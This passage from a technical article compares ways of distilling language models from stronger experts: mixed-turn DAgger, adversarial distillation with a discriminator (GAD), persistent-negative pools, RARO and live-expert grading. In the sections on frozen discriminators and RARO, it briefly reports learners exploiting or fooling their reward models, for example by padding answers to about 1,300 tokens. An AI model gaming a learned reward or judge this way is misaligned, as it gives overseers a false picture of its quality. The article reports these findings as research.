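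Part of the gain over the untrained model comes from learning to submit a repair at all. The untrained 4B model submitted one on 52% of tasks, and cloning raised this to 98%. Mixing turns did not raise the submission rate further, so its advantage over cloning comes from better repairs.

This version of DAgger differs from the original in two ways. The expert's share of turns started at 100% and never fell below 60%, so the learner never acted alone during training. In each round, the learner also trained only on new runs instead of all the data so far. The no-regret argument therefore doesn't apply, and a lower expert share might work better or worse. The high share did help early on. With about 3,000 training samples, the mixed-turn learner solved 20% of the 100-task subset, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation.

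### A discriminator trained on stored answers

The alternative needs no live expert. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which applies the idea behind GAIL to chatbot answers. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts, then trained smaller models without querying it again.

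The discriminator starts as a copy of the learner with an extra output that gives each answer a score, D. For each prompt, it compares the expert's stored answer y_E with a new answer y from the learner, and training reduces:

−log σ(D(y_E) − D(y)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The loss is 0.13 if the expert's answer scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The learner writes eight answers to each prompt, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

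Ye and colleagues compared GAD with sequence-level distillation, which is cloning on the same stored answers. GPT-4o graded the results, with a score of 50 meaning roughly as good as GPT-4o's own reference answer. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

| Learner | Before training | Cloning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
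| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

On prompts from a different source, called Dolly, cloning slightly lowered the scores of all three Qwen models, while GAD raised them.

Longer answers may explain part of GAD's lead. On the main test, the 14B model's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, 319 after cloning and 322 before training, while the expert's averaged 329. The judge's criteria included level of detail, so extra length could have earned a higher score. However, human raters also chose GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison.

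The discriminator has to keep learning alongside the learner. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the learner began exploiting it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Skipping the discriminator's preliminary training also hurt performance, and the 7B model scored 49.0, slightly below cloning.

### Remembering old mistakes

A discriminator that trains only on the learner's latest answers has another weakness. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, point out that its target moves after every update. With unlimited data, the best score for an answer is, up to a constant for each prompt:

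log(the expert's probability of the answer / the learner's probability of it)

Suppose the learner can give a correct answer, an invented one or a refusal. The expert's probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%. The learner used to invent answers half the time, but after an update its probabilities are 30%, 1% and 69%. The best scores are now 1.10 for the correct answer, 1.61 for the invented one and −2.62 for the refusal. The invented answer scores highest because the learner now gives it a fifth as often as the expert does, compared with a third as often for the correct answer. Training then pushes the learner back toward inventing answers, and the cycle can repeat.

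Ma and colleagues' remedy is to keep a pool of earlier comparisons and draw half of the discriminator's training data from it. If the older answers in the example were 30% correct, 50% invented and 20% refusals, the invented answer's score would fall to −1.63, well below the correct answer's 1.10. The learner still trains only on new answers. The pool holds 4,096 comparisons, enough for about 16 training steps, so even the older comparisons are fairly recent.

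They tested a Qwen and a Llama model on four sets of prompts with three AI judges. The pool improved on GAD in all 24 combinations, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points depending on the learner and judge. In one training run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once with the pool, compared with six times with GAD. GAD's average lead over cloning was also more modest in their tests, ranging from 0.1 to 2.4 points, so the choice of judge affects the result about as much as the choice of remedy.

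*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) had already used a similar memory, a pool of all past answers, in RARO, an adversarial method for training models to reason. RARO's critic compares an expert's answer with the learner's and either picks one as the expert's or returns a tie. Without the pool, the learner cycled through a few ways of fooling the critic, and a 1.5B model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with cloning.

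RARO provides stronger evidence for adversarial training than chatbot scores do, because a program can check the answers:

| Task and learner | Cloning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The expert data contained answers but not the reasoning behind them, so cloning had little to copy. RARO's learner could find useful reasoning through practice. The gain on general mathematics, where checking an answer often requires solving the problem, also suggests that learned rewards can help even when checking is not much easier than answering. However, RARO's critic receives the expert's answer, which makes its task easier. Training was less stable on poetry, where the rewards oscillated.

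### What the expert has to provide

| Method | From the expert | Live queries | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Stored answers or runs | No | None, unless tests select the runs |
| Expert corrections | The rest of each run the learner starts | Yes | Unit tests select the runs |
| DAgger with mixed turns | The next turn in every state reached | Yes | None |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the learner's tokens | Yes | Agreement with the expert |
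| GAD, with or without a pool | One stored answer per prompt | No | The discriminator |

A team with ordinary access to a commercial model can use every method in the table except on-policy distillation. If the model might become unavailable, cloning and GAD are safer because the team can collect all the answers in advance.

GAD still requires the model to practice. A chatbot can do this easily because it only has to write text, but an agent also has to run commands and tests in a working copy of the software. GAD's discriminator gives one score to a whole answer, and a single score for dozens of turns would give little indication of which turn went wrong. This may be why reinforcement learning barely improved Li and colleagues' agents, though their small training set is another possible reason.

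### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared expert corrections with an adversarially learned reward on the same multi-turn agent task. The positive results for corrections come from software repair, and those for GAD come from single answers to chat prompts, so their gains can't be compared.

The closest evidence is an experiment by Hong and colleagues on competition mathematics. They trained the same 4B learner on the same problems with GAD and with methods in which a live expert, GPT-5.2-chat, graded the learner's answers. The simplest asked the expert for one overall score. Their own method, ROPD, had the expert compare four of its answers with eight of the learner's, write a list of criteria and check each of the learner's answers against it. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination:

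| Training method | Answering directly | Reasoning at length first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 70.4% |
| GAD | 27.5% | 70.7% |
| Live expert gives one score | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Live expert writes and checks criteria | 65.0% | 75.4% |

Querying the live expert worked far better than using the learned reward when the learner answered directly, but only slightly better when it reasoned first. Hong and colleagues suggest that the direct answers differed so much from the expert's that the discriminator could tell them apart too easily, so its scores did little to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The same problem can stall GAIL. The smaller gap in the second column fits this explanation, but a learner that already scores 70% also has less room to improve.

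This experiment favors a live expert, but as a judge rather than a source of corrections. GPT-5.2-chat could solve about 81% of these problems itself, so its grades were close to those of an answer checker. It would be a less reliable judge of tasks it couldn't do itself. The problems also involved no tools or changing environment, so the experiment doesn't show which approach better handles errors that compound over many turns.

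Researchers have also begun to combine the two approaches. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) trains a learner on both a discriminator's reward and an expert's actions. *TAD* (2026) trains robot policies with a discriminator and a fixed set of expert trajectories, so it needs no live queries. Unlike GAD, it doesn't first train the discriminator separately, and its learner starts by cloning a different set of demonstrations.
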